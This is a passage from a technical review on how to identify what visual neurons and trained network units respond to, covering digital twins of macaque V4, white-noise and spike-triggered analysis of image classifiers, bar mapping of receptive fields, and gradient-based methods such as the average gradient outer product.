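In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction in macaque V4. They searched 500,000 photographs for those with the highest predicted responses (the "best") and the lowest (the "worst"), then showed them to the monkeys in the next recording session. For the median neuron, the typical response to the best photographs was higher than 98.5% of responses to random photographs, while the typical response to the worst was higher than only 5.5%. The worst photographs also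 reduced firing below its level for a blank gray screen, so they suppressed the neurons rather than just failing to excite them.

In the animal, photographs suppressed the neurons more than optimized images did, even though gradient search in a twin often finds an image with a lower predicted response than any photograph. Photographs and optimized images excited the neurons about equally. Willeke and colleagues instead found that optimized images excited neurons more, perhaps because they chose their comparison photographs from a pool one hundredth the size.

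### What the peak leaves out

V4 neurons that prefer similar features are likely to have different least preferred features. The least exciting image is therefore not always the opposite of the most exciting one, and a researcher cannot reliably infer one from the other. Gondur and colleagues described the preferred and least preferred photographs of 219 V4 twins by 34 visual properties, such as contrast, color and line orientation. For each twin, they found the most similar twins by preferred photographs and then by least preferred photographs. The two sets overlapped little more than they did after random shuffling.

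A researcher who knows only a neuron's most exciting input cannot infer what suppresses it. In the simulated divisive normalization neuron, for example, that input showed neither of the two suppressive filters. Noise analysis needs many more inputs, but it revealed both filters without requiring the researcher to suspect suppression in advance.

Gondur and colleagues also measured how well the rest of a V4 twin's response function can be predicted from its extremes. They trained small networks to imitate each twin from a limited set of its responses, then tested them on random photographs. With fewer than 5,000 training images, a mixture of the most and least exciting photographs worked better than a random selection. Either extreme alone worked worse than random selection, and optimized images from both extremes also worked poorly. With enough training images, random selection worked best.

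Gondur and colleagues repeated the test on 219 units of ResNet-50. Because these units end in a rectifier, they have no suppressed range below zero, and the most exciting photographs alone already worked better than random ones. Adding the least exciting photographs still improved the predictions substantially, even when the threshold was raised so that a unit was silent for 95% of images. The researchers explain this with the example of a unit that detects dogs. A model trained only on pictures of dogs may learn small differences between breeds without learning that the unit ignores cats and airplanes.

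Gondur and colleagues asked volunteers which of two photographs would more strongly activate a V4 twin or a ResNet-50 unit, and told them the correct answer after each trial. For the V4 twins, seeing both the most and least exciting images as references improved accuracy, but volunteers did no better with the most exciting images alone than with no references. They judged ResNet-50 units about as well with the most exciting images alone as with both kinds. This result supports describing network units by their most exciting images, at least for human readers, but it covers only ten units from one middle layer.

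A neuron's most and least exciting images together leave much of its response unexplained. In the dual-feature study, the researchers measured how similar each image was to these two. A linear function of the two similarities explained 23% of the variance in the predicted responses of graded V4 neurons, compared with 4% when the reference images were random. The twin itself describes a neuron much more fully than the two images that a search extracts from it.

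### Accurate predictions and mechanism

A twin can predict a neuron's responses well without working the way the neuron does. For example, Gondur and colleagues predicted the responses of V4 neurons from weighted sums of ResNet-50 features, taken either before or after the rectifier. The rectified features gave better predictions, even though the unrectified features, which can be negative as well as positive, seem closer to neurons that are both excited and suppressed.

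The researchers argue that a weighted sum can pair any rectified feature that excites a V4 neuron with any other that suppresses it. Before the rectifier, each feature has a fixed opposite, and the network's opposites do not match those of V4. When the researchers added a layer that recombined the features before rectifying them, the features from before and after the network's rectifier predicted V4 responses about equally well. The first comparison had therefore measured the flexibility of the readout, and the researchers do not conclude that V4 neurons behave like rectified units.

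Willeke and colleagues found that the most exciting images for V4 neurons resemble feature visualizations from Inception V1, and suggest that brains and networks may use similar computations. Some of the resemblance may instead come from the twin, because they optimized the images through the shared ResNet-50, which is an image classifier like Inception V1. Repeating the search with twins fitted without a pretrained classifier would help separate the two explanations. The journal's editors call the evidence generally solid but ask for more controls on how the results depend on modeling choices.

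The dual-feature study included one such check. The researchers passed the extreme images for V4 to a different type of network, trained only on neural responses, and that network also predicted extreme responses. This makes it less likely that the result depends on a quirk of one twin, but the check does not identify the circuit. A neuron's firing can fall because other neurons inhibit it or because they excite it less, and a twin fitted to spike counts cannot distinguish the two. The same limit applies to the suppressive filters of STC and the subunit model.

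Researchers could also apply the older methods to a twin, which can process as much noise as STC needs. But they fitted these twins using photographs, so the twins' responses to noise may be wrong, and only recordings from the animal could confirm those responses. A trained image classifier does not have this problem, because researchers can probe the network itself with noise instead of a model of it.

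## White noise and bars shown to trained image classifiers

Since 2016, a handful of studies have shown trained networks laboratory stimuli, including white noise, simple shapes and bars. Most of these networks are now old. AlexNet, for example, won the ImageNet competition in 2012.

### Classification images

The most direct use of white noise treated a whole classifier as the system. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, adapted a method that Ahumada introduced to the study of human vision in 1996. An observer sees one of two faint signals hidden in noise and decides which one it was. On some trials the noise happens to resemble one of the signals and pushes the observer toward that answer. The experimenter sorts the trials by answer and computes

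c = (average noise when the answer was 2) − (average noise when the answer was 1).

The result is a classification image, which estimates the template that the observer uses, just as the spike-triggered average (STA) estimates a neuron's filter.

Borji and Lin first applied this design to networks that distinguish two digits, such as 1 and 7. With about 10 million trials, the classification images highlighted the regions that separate the two digits. When the stimuli were noise without a digit, the classification images were similar but fainter.

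With more than two classes, the researcher averages the noise images that the network assigns to each class. Even for a linear classifier, this average is not the filter of that class. If the classifier computes a score wⱼ·x + bⱼ for each class j and picks the highest, then under Gaussian noise Stein's lemma makes the average for class j proportional to

Σ βⱼₖ (wⱼ − wₖ),

summed over the other classes k. The weight βⱼₖ depends on how much of the noise lies on the border between classes j and k. The average therefore contrasts a digit with its main competitors for noise images, which may not be the digits that people write most similarly.

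### Noise templates for digits and photographs

Borji and Lin fed a million white-noise images to a small convolutional network that classified 99.2% of handwritten test digits correctly. The network put most of the noise images in class 8. Borji and Lin then averaged the images in each class, and people could easily recognize the averages for the digits 0 to 7.

Borji and Lin measured how much information the averages carry by using them as templates. They assigned each test image to the class whose template had the largest dot product with it. They repeated this with other templates, and with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes.

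| Templates | Correct on digits | Correct on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise averages, convolutional network | 25.8% | 23.7% |
| Noise averages, logistic regression | 47.6% | – |
| Average training image of each class | 63.1% | 28.7% |
| Weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% | – |

Chance is 10% in both columns. The network classifies nearly every digit correctly, so the first score also measures how often the templates predict the network's answers, which is only 25% to 27% of the time.

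Logistic regression is a linear classifier, so its weights are its true filters. The noise averages recovered only part of those weights' ability to classify digits. They did not look like digits, yet they classified almost twice as many digits correctly as the recognizable averages from the convolutional network. Borji and Lin suggest that the recognizable averages show that convolutional networks are similar to human vision. This suggestion calls for caution, because how much a template looked like a digit did not indicate how well it classified them.

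For ImageNet, Borji and Lin used a million 32 by 32 pixel images of structured noise, described below. The templates from ResNet-152, the best of seven networks, correctly classified 90 of 50,000 photographs (0.18%), compared with 50 expected by chance. ResNet-152 put no noise images in 564 of the 1,000 classes, and the other networks left between 539 and 999 classes empty. GoogLeNet, the network used in most of the feature visualization studies, put all million images in the same class, so the average for that class is the average of the noise and contains no information about the network.

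Borji and Lin expect better results with more samples. However, the networks were trained on 224 by 224 pixel images, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the noise from the effect of the small images.

Noise was better at exposing a planted feature. Borji and Lin added a small x-shaped patch to the top left corner of half of the zeros in a training set and relabeled those images as ones. The trained network performed almost perfectly on clean digits but classified every zero with the patch as a one. Its classification images showed a strong signal where the patch had been. The average gradient over the training images showed the location of a similar patch less clearly. White noise could reveal the problem because it varies every pixel. Clean digits would not have revealed it, since their corners are blank.

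### Spike-triggered analysis of single units

Borji and Lin also computed STAs for single units from a million random images. In the first layer, the STAs matched the trained weights. We would expect this from the theory, because a first-layer unit has one filter and, in the digit network, receives only 25 pixels. A million Gaussian images would be enough to estimate that filter to within about a third of a degree if half of them activated the unit. The match confirms that the method works in a case where the true filter is known. In deeper layers, the STAs showed oriented edges and other structure, but Borji and Lin had no true filters to compare them with.

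Some units in the CIFAR-10 network gave no filter with the rectifier, so Borji and Lin replaced it in the convolutional layers with the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that also lets negative values through. The resulting STAs describe the altered network instead of the original. Measuring each unit's weighted sum before the rectifier would have left the network unchanged, but it would not help with a unit whose inputs from the previous layer are all zero.

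They left spike-triggered covariance (STC) for future work, but Richert, Fisher and colleagues (2016) had already applied it to artificial units in *Fundamental principles of cortical computation*. Their network was a four-level model of visual cortex, not an image classifier, and it learned without labels by predicting the next frame of nature documentaries. They showed 500,000 random color frames of 10 by 10 pixels to units in the output layer of the first level.

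Richert and colleagues displayed five excitatory filters and three suppressive ones for each of four example units. One unit preferred horizontal patterns and had one excitatory filter much stronger than the rest. Another preferred diagonal patterns and had several strong excitatory filters. The suppressive filters differed from the excitatory ones in position, preferred pattern or both. They conclude that the units resemble complex cells, because the units have several excitatory filters with different phases but similar preferences.

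This network was unusually well suited to white noise because each group of 400 units in the input layer adjusts its threshold until about 70 are active, whatever the stimulus. Richert and colleagues note that the standard version of their learning method can give either no response or far too many responses to white noise. The fixed number of active units may explain some of the suppressive filters, since a pattern that activates other units more strongly can silence the unit being analyzed. The output units also receive feedback and their own earlier activity, and dependence on earlier activity can create false filters in STC.

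The same researchers stopped using noise for top-level units. They looked for the video frames to which each unit was most selective, then searched combinations of 1,000 patterns common in the training video for an optimized image.

### Simple shapes in AlexNet

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, gave AlexNet a test designed for neurons in V4. They showed it 362 white shapes on a black background, made by rotating 51 basic outlines. In the convolutional layers, the range of activations for the shapes was about as wide as the range for 362 random photographs, or wider. From the first fully connected layer onward, the range for shapes was a third to a half of that for photographs. Across all layers, 13% of units responded to none of the shapes, and another 7% responded to only one.

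The researchers then fitted a standard model of V4 neurons to each unit's responses. The model multiplies two bell-shaped curves, one for how sharply a shape's boundary bends and one for where around the shape the bend occurs. It fitted many units about as well as it fits V4 neurons. In an untrained copy of the network, only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5 with the model, and none matched the highest correlations found in the trained network, so the architecture alone does not explain the result.

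A good fit to the shapes did not always identify the feature a unit detects. For one unit in the second layer, the model's predictions correlated with the activations at 0.78, and the fit suggested that the unit preferred a sharp corner pointing to the upper left. But the photographs that activated the unit most showed that it responds to lines and textures of a particular orientation, whether or not they are part of an object's outline. Moving the shapes by 13 pixels also changed which ones the unit preferred, although its overall response remained at 87% of the maximum.

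Responses to the shapes were sometimes more informative in deeper layers, even though the shapes activated the units weakly. Of the ten most V4-like units in the output layer, five were for animals such as wolves and foxes, and these preferred shapes with points at the top. The other five were for rounded objects such as golf balls and bathing caps. The units' responses to shapes therefore reflected a property of their categories. But the best photograph activated these output units more than eight times as strongly as the best shape, compared with about twice as strongly for similar units in the second to fourth layers. Pospisil and colleagues suggest that these units need several properties, including shape, texture and color.

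### Mapping receptive fields with bars

Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether simple bars can locate the part of the image that affects a unit. Neurophysiologists often start an experiment by finding this region, called the receptive field. A network's connections determine the field's largest possible extent, but a unit may depend mainly on a small part of that area.

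Fu showed 33,984 black or white bars of different lengths, widths, orientations and positions to units in AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18. Each map was built up as follows:

1. Keep the bars that activate the unit at least half as strongly as the best bar.
2. Draw each of these bars in white at its position, even if it was black in the experiment.
3. Multiply each drawing by the unit's activation and add the drawings together.

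For comparison, Fu made reference maps from the 100 photograph patches that activated each unit most. The main reference map came from guided backpropagation, which works back from a unit to the pixels and keeps only positive contributions at each rectifier. Fu measured the overlap between the two maps as the area they share divided by the area covered by at least one of them.

In AlexNet, the average overlap was highest in the second convolutional layer and fell after that. It also decreased with depth in VGG16, while ResNet18 showed no clear trend. The estimated centers gave a similar result. For excitatory regions in AlexNet, the horizontal positions of the bar-map and reference centers had a correlation of 0.81 in the second layer and a lower one in deeper layers. Part of this drop may be statistical, because the reference centers in deeper layers nearly all lie close to the middle, which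 leaves little variation to correlate. But the bar-map centers also became more scattered.

Fu tested three explanations for the disagreement.

To check the reference maps, Fu made a second set by covering small parts of the same photographs with noise and recording how much the activation changed. The two sets agreed almost perfectly.

**Bars may not activate the units enough.** No unit in AlexNet responded more strongly to a bar than to the photograph that activated it most. For most units, the best bar produced less than half the average activation of the ten best photographs, and some units gave no positive response to any bar.

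**The units may need colored stimuli.** One unit in AlexNet's third layer preferred magenta, and black and white bars mapped its receptive field to the wrong side. Colored bars corrected the map and helped with some other units too, but overlap still fell with depth. A unit's sensitivity to color did not predict how well black and white bars mapped it.

The evidence favors the second explanation, but the comparison gave photographs two advantages. Fu searched every position in 50,000 photographs, or millions of patches, but tested fewer than 34,000 bars. Fu also scaled the photographs to a standard deviation of 1 in each color channel, while the bars had pixel values of 1 and −1. Some pixels in the photographs must therefore have been brighter or darker than any bar, and higher contrast alone can raise an activation.

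The search for the best photograph also explains why Fu's results seem to conflict with those of Pospisil and colleagues. Pospisil and colleagues compared shapes with random photographs, many of which hardly activate a given unit either. Fu compared the best bar with the best photograph from a very large collection.

The first explanation deserves attention despite the near-perfect agreement between the two kinds of reference map. Both start from the same photographs, so they share any bias in that selection. Fu measured their agreement by correlation, after showing that correlation overestimates the similarity of maps with many pixels near zero. In addition, most reference maps in the third to fifth layers were round spots near the center, and any two such spots correlate well.

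Fu acknowledges that guided backpropagation may underestimate a receptive field's size because it discards negative gradients. Covering a patch with noise may barely change the response of a unit that already prefers fine detail. Gradient ascent, a third possible reference, depends on its starting image.

A nonlinear unit may also have no single correct map, because it can depend on different image regions for different inputs. A map made with bars and a map made with photographs could differ and each be correct for its own stimuli.

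### Why simple stimuli activate deeper units less

White noise can reveal filters near the input because those filters cover so few pixels that a random image can resemble one by chance. The table gives the closest match expected among a million Gaussian noise images, measured by the cosine of the angle between image and pattern. A value of 1 is a perfect match apart from contrast.

| Pattern | Values | Closest match |
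|---|---|---|
| Gray filter, 5 × 5 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Color filter, 11 × 11 (AlexNet's first layer) | 363 | 0.25 |
| Gray image, 28 × 28 | 784 | 0.17 |
| Color image, 227 × 227 | 154,587 | 0.012 |

A deeper unit is not a single linear filter and may respond to many versions of its preferred pattern, but noise is still unlikely to produce a large pattern such as a dog's head. Averaging across noise images can still recover a large filter if the unit's response is graded, but not if the unit does not respond to the noise at all.

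Deep layers may also respond similarly to different noise images. If a unit averages a feature over 100 independent positions, the standard deviation of its activation across noise images is a tenth of the feature's standard deviation at one position. This similarity would help explain why several ImageNet networks put nearly all the noise images in one or two classes.

Bars avoid part of the problem because they closely match edge filters. But they contain little texture, and Fu suggests that many deeper units respond best to a combination of texture, color and shape.

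Simple stimuli may also not be enough for early layers if the goal is to identify a whole network. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) used trained networks as targets and measured how clearly different sets of images distinguished the right model from competing ones. Photographs and rendered objects worked better than textures and noise for every target, even in early layers. However, the comparison was uneven because the texture and noise set had 135 images, while each of the others had at least 3,000.

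Depth alone does not make simple stimuli ineffective. *Manifolds and Modules* (2025) found that gratings and moving patterns activated every layer of a network model of mouse visual cortex about as strongly as natural video did. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) likewise used gratings to measure the tuning of 108 units at the final stage of the visual encoder in digital twins of mouse V1. These results are compatible with the pattern in classifiers, because a network that predicts neurons in early visual areas may not need units that respond only to whole objects.

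### Structured noise

One remedy is to generate random images that contain some of the structure of real ones. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) used white noise to recover the filters of two simulated units almost perfectly, one with the STA and one with STC, but cautions that white noise is not necessarily better than structured stimuli.

Borji and Lin made structured noise for handwritten digits in four steps:

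1. Describe each of the 60,000 training digits as a sum of 960 small striped patterns.
2. Find the 250 combinations of these patterns that account for most of the variation between digits.
3. Choose a random strength for each combination, within the range that occurs in real digits.
4. Add the combinations to produce an image.

With a million of these images, template accuracy on digits rose from 25.8% to 35.5%. The same method gave 41.2% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 23.7% to 21.7%, so structure does not always help. Classes could also still be nearly empty. The clothing network classified nearly half of the million images as bags and only three as sandals.

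Structured noise may score better without describing the unit better. Without whitening, the average is biased toward patterns that are common in the noise, so noise made from digits will make the average look more like a digit even if the unit's filter does not. Whitening can correct this bias in the directions that the noise covers, but 250 combinations leave at least 534 of the 784 dimensions untested. The images also may not be Gaussian, so STC could produce false filters.

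The problem is clearer with more realistic stimuli. Borji and Lin also generated images with networks trained on digits just long enough to produce faint digit-like structure. About 100 images were then enough for recognizable averages. If the generator produced perfect digits, a classifier with 99.2% accuracy would sort nearly all of them correctly, and the averages would be the average digit of each class. These average digits score 63.1%, far more than the noise templates, but they describe the digits and would be almost the same for any accurate classifier.

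A milder option preserves only the values that occur at each pixel. *Training Spiking Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* (2017) describes random stimuli in which each pixel is copied from the same position in a randomly chosen digit. The borders stay mostly blank, as in real digits, but neighboring pixels are no longer correlated. The paper computes averages for hidden units from these stimuli and real digits, and reports features that cover the whole image and characterize particular digits. The pixels are independent but not Gaussian, so the averages can still be biased for strongly nonlinear units.

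Another way to add structure is to put noise on top of a fixed image. According to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, this reduces the number of trials in experiments with people from thousands to several hundred. The result then applies to inputs near that image, as with noise centered on an input that activates a unit.

Song, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, used this method to compare networks with people. They added 20,000 random combinations of striped patterns to a face midway between the average male and female faces. VGG-Face, a network that had first learned to identify individuals, classified each result as male or female. Sixteen people did the same with 1,000 images each. The correlation between the network's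 and the people's classification images was 0.73. For AlexNet, which had first learned to classify objects, the correlation with people was −0.04.

Song and colleagues then used each classification image as a template to sort 26,902 real faces by sex. The template from VGG-Face separated female from male faces by 1.62 standard deviations, and the one from people by 1.58. A template with shuffled pixels gave 0.30. AlexNet's template gave −0.35, a small separation in the wrong direction, even though AlexNet classified 89.3% of test faces correctly. The researchers conclude that AlexNet relies on completely different information from people. Another possible explanation is that the template describes how AlexNet responds to noise on one artificial face but not how it classifies real faces.

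## Finding relevant directions from gradients on natural inputs

The spike-triggered average (STA) and spike-triggered covariance (STC) infer a unit's filters from its activations alone. A trained network also provides exact gradients, which point along relevant directions even when the inputs are photographs, so a gradient-based method does not need white noise.

### The gradient as a local linear filter

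Near an input x₀, a smooth response function is approximately linear:

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)·(x − x₀)

The gradient ∇f(x₀) acts as a filter that is valid only near x₀. A network of rectifiers is piecewise linear, so the linear approximation given by the gradient is exact in a small region around almost every input.

For a linear-nonlinear (LN) unit f(x) = N(k₁·x, …, k_m·x), the chain rule gives

∇f(x) = N₁k₁ + … + N_mk_m,

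where Nᵢ is the slope of N with respect to the ith filter output at x. Every gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the filters and lies in the relevant subspace. The argument concerns one input at a time, so it holds for any distribution of inputs. By contrast, Stein's lemma links the STA to the average gradient only for Gaussian inputs.

Two examples from the section on natural images show the difference. For the unit that depends on only one of two correlated pixels, the gradient never has a component along the other pixel, because changing that pixel alone does not change the activation. In the example with only four stimuli, if the unit is max(0, w·x − 0.7) instead of a step, the STA is still 37 degrees from the filter w, but the gradient at the one active stimulus equals w.

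Exact gradients also need far fewer inputs than the STA. For the rectified unit with a threshold of 3, the gradient at a single active input gives the filter exactly. Finding an active input takes about 740 noise images on average, while the STA needs 11 million to come within 5 degrees of the filter.

### The average gradient outer product

A unit with several filters has different gradients at different inputs, so the researcher has to combine them. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is the matrix

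G = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ],

where E is the average over whatever inputs the researcher chooses. Its range lies in the relevant subspace:

1. If v is perpendicular to every filter, then ∇f(x)·v = 0 at every x, so Gv = E[∇f(x)(∇f(x)·v)] = 0.
2. G is symmetric, so its range is perpendicular to every such v and therefore lies in the span of the filters.

For any direction v of length 1, vᵀGv is the average squared slope of f along v. The eigenvectors of G with the largest eigenvalues are thus the directions in which a small change to the input affects the unit most. G misses a relevant direction only if the slope along it is zero at essentially all the chosen inputs. Baptista, O'Reilly and Xie (*TrIM*, 2024) note that the range of G is the whole relevant subspace under mild conditions. They contrast this with inverse regression, a family of statistical methods. Like the STA and STC, these methods examine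 which inputs accompany a given response, and they can miss relevant directions.

Under Gaussian noise, the STA reflects the average gradient and the STC reflects the average Hessian, so positive and negative values can cancel in both. The diagonal entries of the AGOP, G, average squared slopes, which cannot cancel. G can therefore detect the unit f(x) = x₁x₂x₃, which both the STA and the STC miss. The unit's gradient is (x₂x₃, x₁x₃, x₁x₂), with zeros for any other inputs. Under standard Gaussian noise, the diagonal entry of G for x₁ is E[x₂²]E[x₃²] = 1, and the entries for x₂ and x₃ are also 1. The off-diagonal entry for x₁ and x₂ is E[x₁]E[x₂]E[x₃²] = 0, and the other off-diagonal entries are also 0. G is therefore the identity matrix on the three relevant directions and zero everywhere else.

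| Unit | Average gradient | Average Hessian | AGOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, w·x) | 0.5w | 0.399wwᵀ | 0.5wwᵀ |
| x₁² + x₂² | 0 | diag(2, 2, 0) | diag(4, 4, 0) |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 0 | 0 | diag(1, 1, 1) |

Every Wiener order contributes to the AGOP. If Vₙ is the variance that the nth order explains under standard Gaussian noise, the AGOP's eigenvalues add up to V₁ + 2V₂ + 3V₃ + ⋯. The triple product has only a third-order term, with variance 1, so the eigenvalues of its AGOP add up to 3.

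Three inputs are enough to find the triple product's subspace. The gradients at (1, 1, 1), (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 3) are (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 2) and (6, 3, 2), which span all three directions. Three inputs are still enough if the image has 784 pixels. More inputs improve the estimates of the eigenvalues, which, unlike the subspace, depend on the input distribution.

For large images, G would be as unwieldy as the STC matrix, but the researcher can find the same leading eigenvectors without building it, by taking a singular value decomposition of the list of gradients. Principal component analysis (PCA) of the gradients is nearly the same, except that standard PCA first subtracts the mean gradient. A linear unit has the same gradient for every input, so this subtraction would reduce all its gradients to zero.

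### Local filters in auditory cortex

Neuroscientists cannot measure a neuron's gradient, but they can compute the gradient of a digital twin. At the 2025 meeting of Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference, David, Norman-Haignere and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional neural networks describe encoding subspaces of local circuits in auditory cortex*, presented a study that did this for neurons in the auditory cortex of ferrets. The full account is by Wingert, Parida and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional neural network models describe the encoding subspace of local circuits*. They played thousands of short natural sounds to four awake animals and analyzed the responses as follows:

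1. They fitted a four-layer convolutional network to the firing rates of all the neurons at a recording site.
2. For each neuron, they computed the gradient of the predicted rate with respect to the last 250 milliseconds of sound, and repeated this every 10 milliseconds. With 32 frequency bands and 25 time steps, each gradient is a filter with 800 values.
3. They applied PCA to these filters and kept the components that held 90% of the variance.
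4. They fitted a new, smaller network that received only the outputs of those components.

Most neurons needed between 2 and 10 components, with a mean of 7 across 1,751 neurons. The first three accounted for 81% of the variance on average. A model restricted to these components kept nearly all of the full network's predictive power. On sounds not used for fitting, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses, corrected for neural noise, was 0.650 for the full network and 0.633 for the restricted model. An LN model with one filter reached 0.435.

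The form of N also mattered. When Wingert and colleagues restricted N to a quadratic function of the component outputs, the model did better than the LN model but worse than the unrestricted one. A second-order Wiener series would have the same limitation even with the right directions.

Plots of the firing rate against each component's output resembled those of familiar types of neuron. Along the first component, the rate often rose or fell steadily, as in an LN neuron with one filter. Along later components, it more often fell for large outputs of either sign, as in the divisive normalization neuron along its suppressive filters. For a minority, the rate rose in both directions, as in a complex cell. Neurons at the same site had more similar subspaces than neurons at different sites, but their responses to sound were only weakly correlated (median 0.09). Two neurons can share relevant directions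 and still respond to different sounds because they combine the filter outputs differently.

The filters come from the gradients of the fitted network, which can be wrong even when its predictions are good. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) gives a simple example. The function x₂ + cos(n²x₁)/n never differs from x₂ by more than 1/n, but its slope along x₁ can be as large as n. A network could fit one of these functions closely and have the gradients of the other. In the ferret study, the restricted model's performance is evidence against a serious error of this kind, since badly wrong directions would have removed information the model needed to predict the recorded responses. It cannot reveal relevant directions that the full network missed, and there may be some, since a correlation of 0.65 corresponds to about 42% of the predictable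 variance.

### Do trained weights mirror the AGOP?

In 2022, a group of machine learning researchers proposed that networks build the AGOP into their own weights during training. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, published in *Science* in 2024, call this the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an assumed form for a solution). Let W be the weight matrix of a layer, with one row per neuron. The ansatz states that

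WᵀW ∝ G,

where G is the AGOP of the network's output with respect to that layer's input. For a direction v of length 1, vᵀWᵀWv is the sum of the squared responses of the layer's neurons, before the nonlinearity. The ansatz therefore means that a layer amplifies a direction in proportion to its effect on the output.

Part of this is automatic. The gradient with respect to a layer's input is a weighted sum of the rows of W, so the AGOP cannot contain directions outside their span. But the rows of a wide layer usually span the whole input space, in which case this constraint excludes nothing. The ansatz is a much stronger claim because it specifies the relative strength of every direction.

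In fully connected networks trained on four face classification tasks, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.97 between the two matrices in the first layer. In networks with five hidden layers trained on 121 tabular datasets, the median correlation was above 0.85. They started the first layer's weights near zero to reduce the influence of the random initial values. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023) reports a similar match for image patches, with high correlations in AlexNet, VGG and ResNets trained on ImageNet. According to *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), the similarity is typically high but below 1, and depends on the initialization, architecture, data and training procedure.

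One of the face classifiers also provides a test of the AGOP. It detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy, but the diagonal of its AGOP, which gives the average squared slope for each pixel, was largest around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with those of one person reduced accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. Replacing the eyes in the same way reduced it by 27.2 points, to slightly above chance. The AGOP had identified a region that the network used and that people would probably not have guessed.

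Tansley and colleagues examined when the ansatz holds. For a network with two linear layers, G = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁. If the layers are balanced, meaning that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, this becomes

G = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)².

The first layer's WᵀW is then the square root of the AGOP. With L linear layers it is the Lth root, so the original formula needs an exponent that depends on depth. Taking a root changes the relative sizes of the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors. Tansley and colleagues prove that the result holds throughout idealized training if the layers start balanced. They also prove that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, brings unbalanced layers into balance over time.

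They also show that the ansatz can fail for nonlinear networks. The function max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) needs two hidden neurons, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so WᵀW is the identity matrix. If all four combinations of signs are equally likely, the AGOP has ½ on the diagonal and ¼ off it, and no power of this matrix is proportional to the identity. Adding a third neuron with weights (1, 1) and no effect on the output makes WᵀW proportional to the AGOP without changing the function, so whether the ansatz holds can depend on how a network implements a function.

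In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) derive a different formula for WᵀW that must hold whenever training with weight decay has converged. This formula averages the product of each layer input and the gradient of the loss (the error that training minimizes). They argue that the ansatz usually works because, in a related class of models, the two formulas have the same structure and differ only in how they weight pairs of training examples.

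To distinguish between the formulas, they trained a network on the target 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, with nearly every input equal to (1, 1, 0, 0). The target's gradient at that input is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so the AGOP is concentrated almost entirely on x₁ and x₂. The weights mainly represent x₃ and x₄, whose product has a coefficient 50 times larger. The cosine similarity with WᵀW was below 0.068 for the AGOP and 0.994 for the new formula.

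This case is artificial, but it shows a risk of selecting directions by eigenvalue. Only one input in 100,000 differed from (1, 1, 0, 0), and the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) alone accounts for about 96% of the sum of the target's AGOP eigenvalues. A researcher who kept just enough directions to reach 90% of the total, as in the ferret study, would discard x₃ and x₄ and get a description that is accurate for typical inputs but badly wrong for the rare ones.

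When the ansatz holds, a researcher can tell from the weights alone which directions matter most to the output. Measuring the AGOP directly is safer, though, and the gradients take little compute. For a unit in the middle of a network, the researcher has to measure it directly, because the ansatz concerns the network's output.

### Inputs with no gradient

A rectified unit has a zero gradient whenever it is inactive. If a unit is active on one photograph in a thousand, a collection of 50,000 photographs provides only about 50 useful gradients. That may be enough for a unit with a few filters, but not for one with hundreds. The usual remedy, as in activation maximization, is to take the gradient of the weighted sum before the rectifier. Saturation causes a similar problem at the other end of the range. When a classifier assigns a class a probability near 1, that probability barely changes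 with the input, so researchers should use the gradient of the raw score instead.

Gradients can't find the relevant direction for a unit that jumps between two values. A unit that outputs 1 if w·x exceeds 0.7 and 0 otherwise has zero gradient on both sides of the jump, so its AGOP is zero for any set of photographs. With Gaussian noise, the STA still recovers w, because it uses activations across many inputs instead of the slope at each one.

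### Directions that natural inputs do not cover

The gradient measures how the activation would change along every direction, including directions in which photographs never vary. Suppose a unit's activation is f(x) = x₁ + 5x₂ and x₂ is always zero in the data, like a corner pixel in images of handwritten digits. The gradient is (1, 5), which is 79 degrees from (1, 0), the only direction in which real inputs change the activation.

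Training can leave such directions in place. The update to a first-layer weight is proportional to the value of its input pixel, so without weight decay the weights of a pixel that is always zero keep their random starting values. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) describes a more general result by Melamed and colleagues, that if the data occupy a low-dimensional linear subspace, a trained network's gradients perpendicular to that subspace are large and change very little from their initial values. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) found that in ordinary image classifiers, gradients rapidly align early in training with the directions in which images vary, but this alignment deteriorates as the model increasingly fits the labels.

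One remedy is to weight each direction by how much the inputs vary along it. This means replacing G with C₀^½GC₀^½, where C₀ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the example, this removes x₂ and leaves x₁. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) applies the same idea to a network's internal activations by dropping directions with almost no variance and rescaling the rest before analyzing the gradients.

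Whether to correct the direction depends on what the description is for. The direction (1, 5) correctly describes the unit's response function, and someone could exploit x₂ to fool the network. The corrected direction describes how the unit behaves on photographs.

### Units without a small relevant subspace

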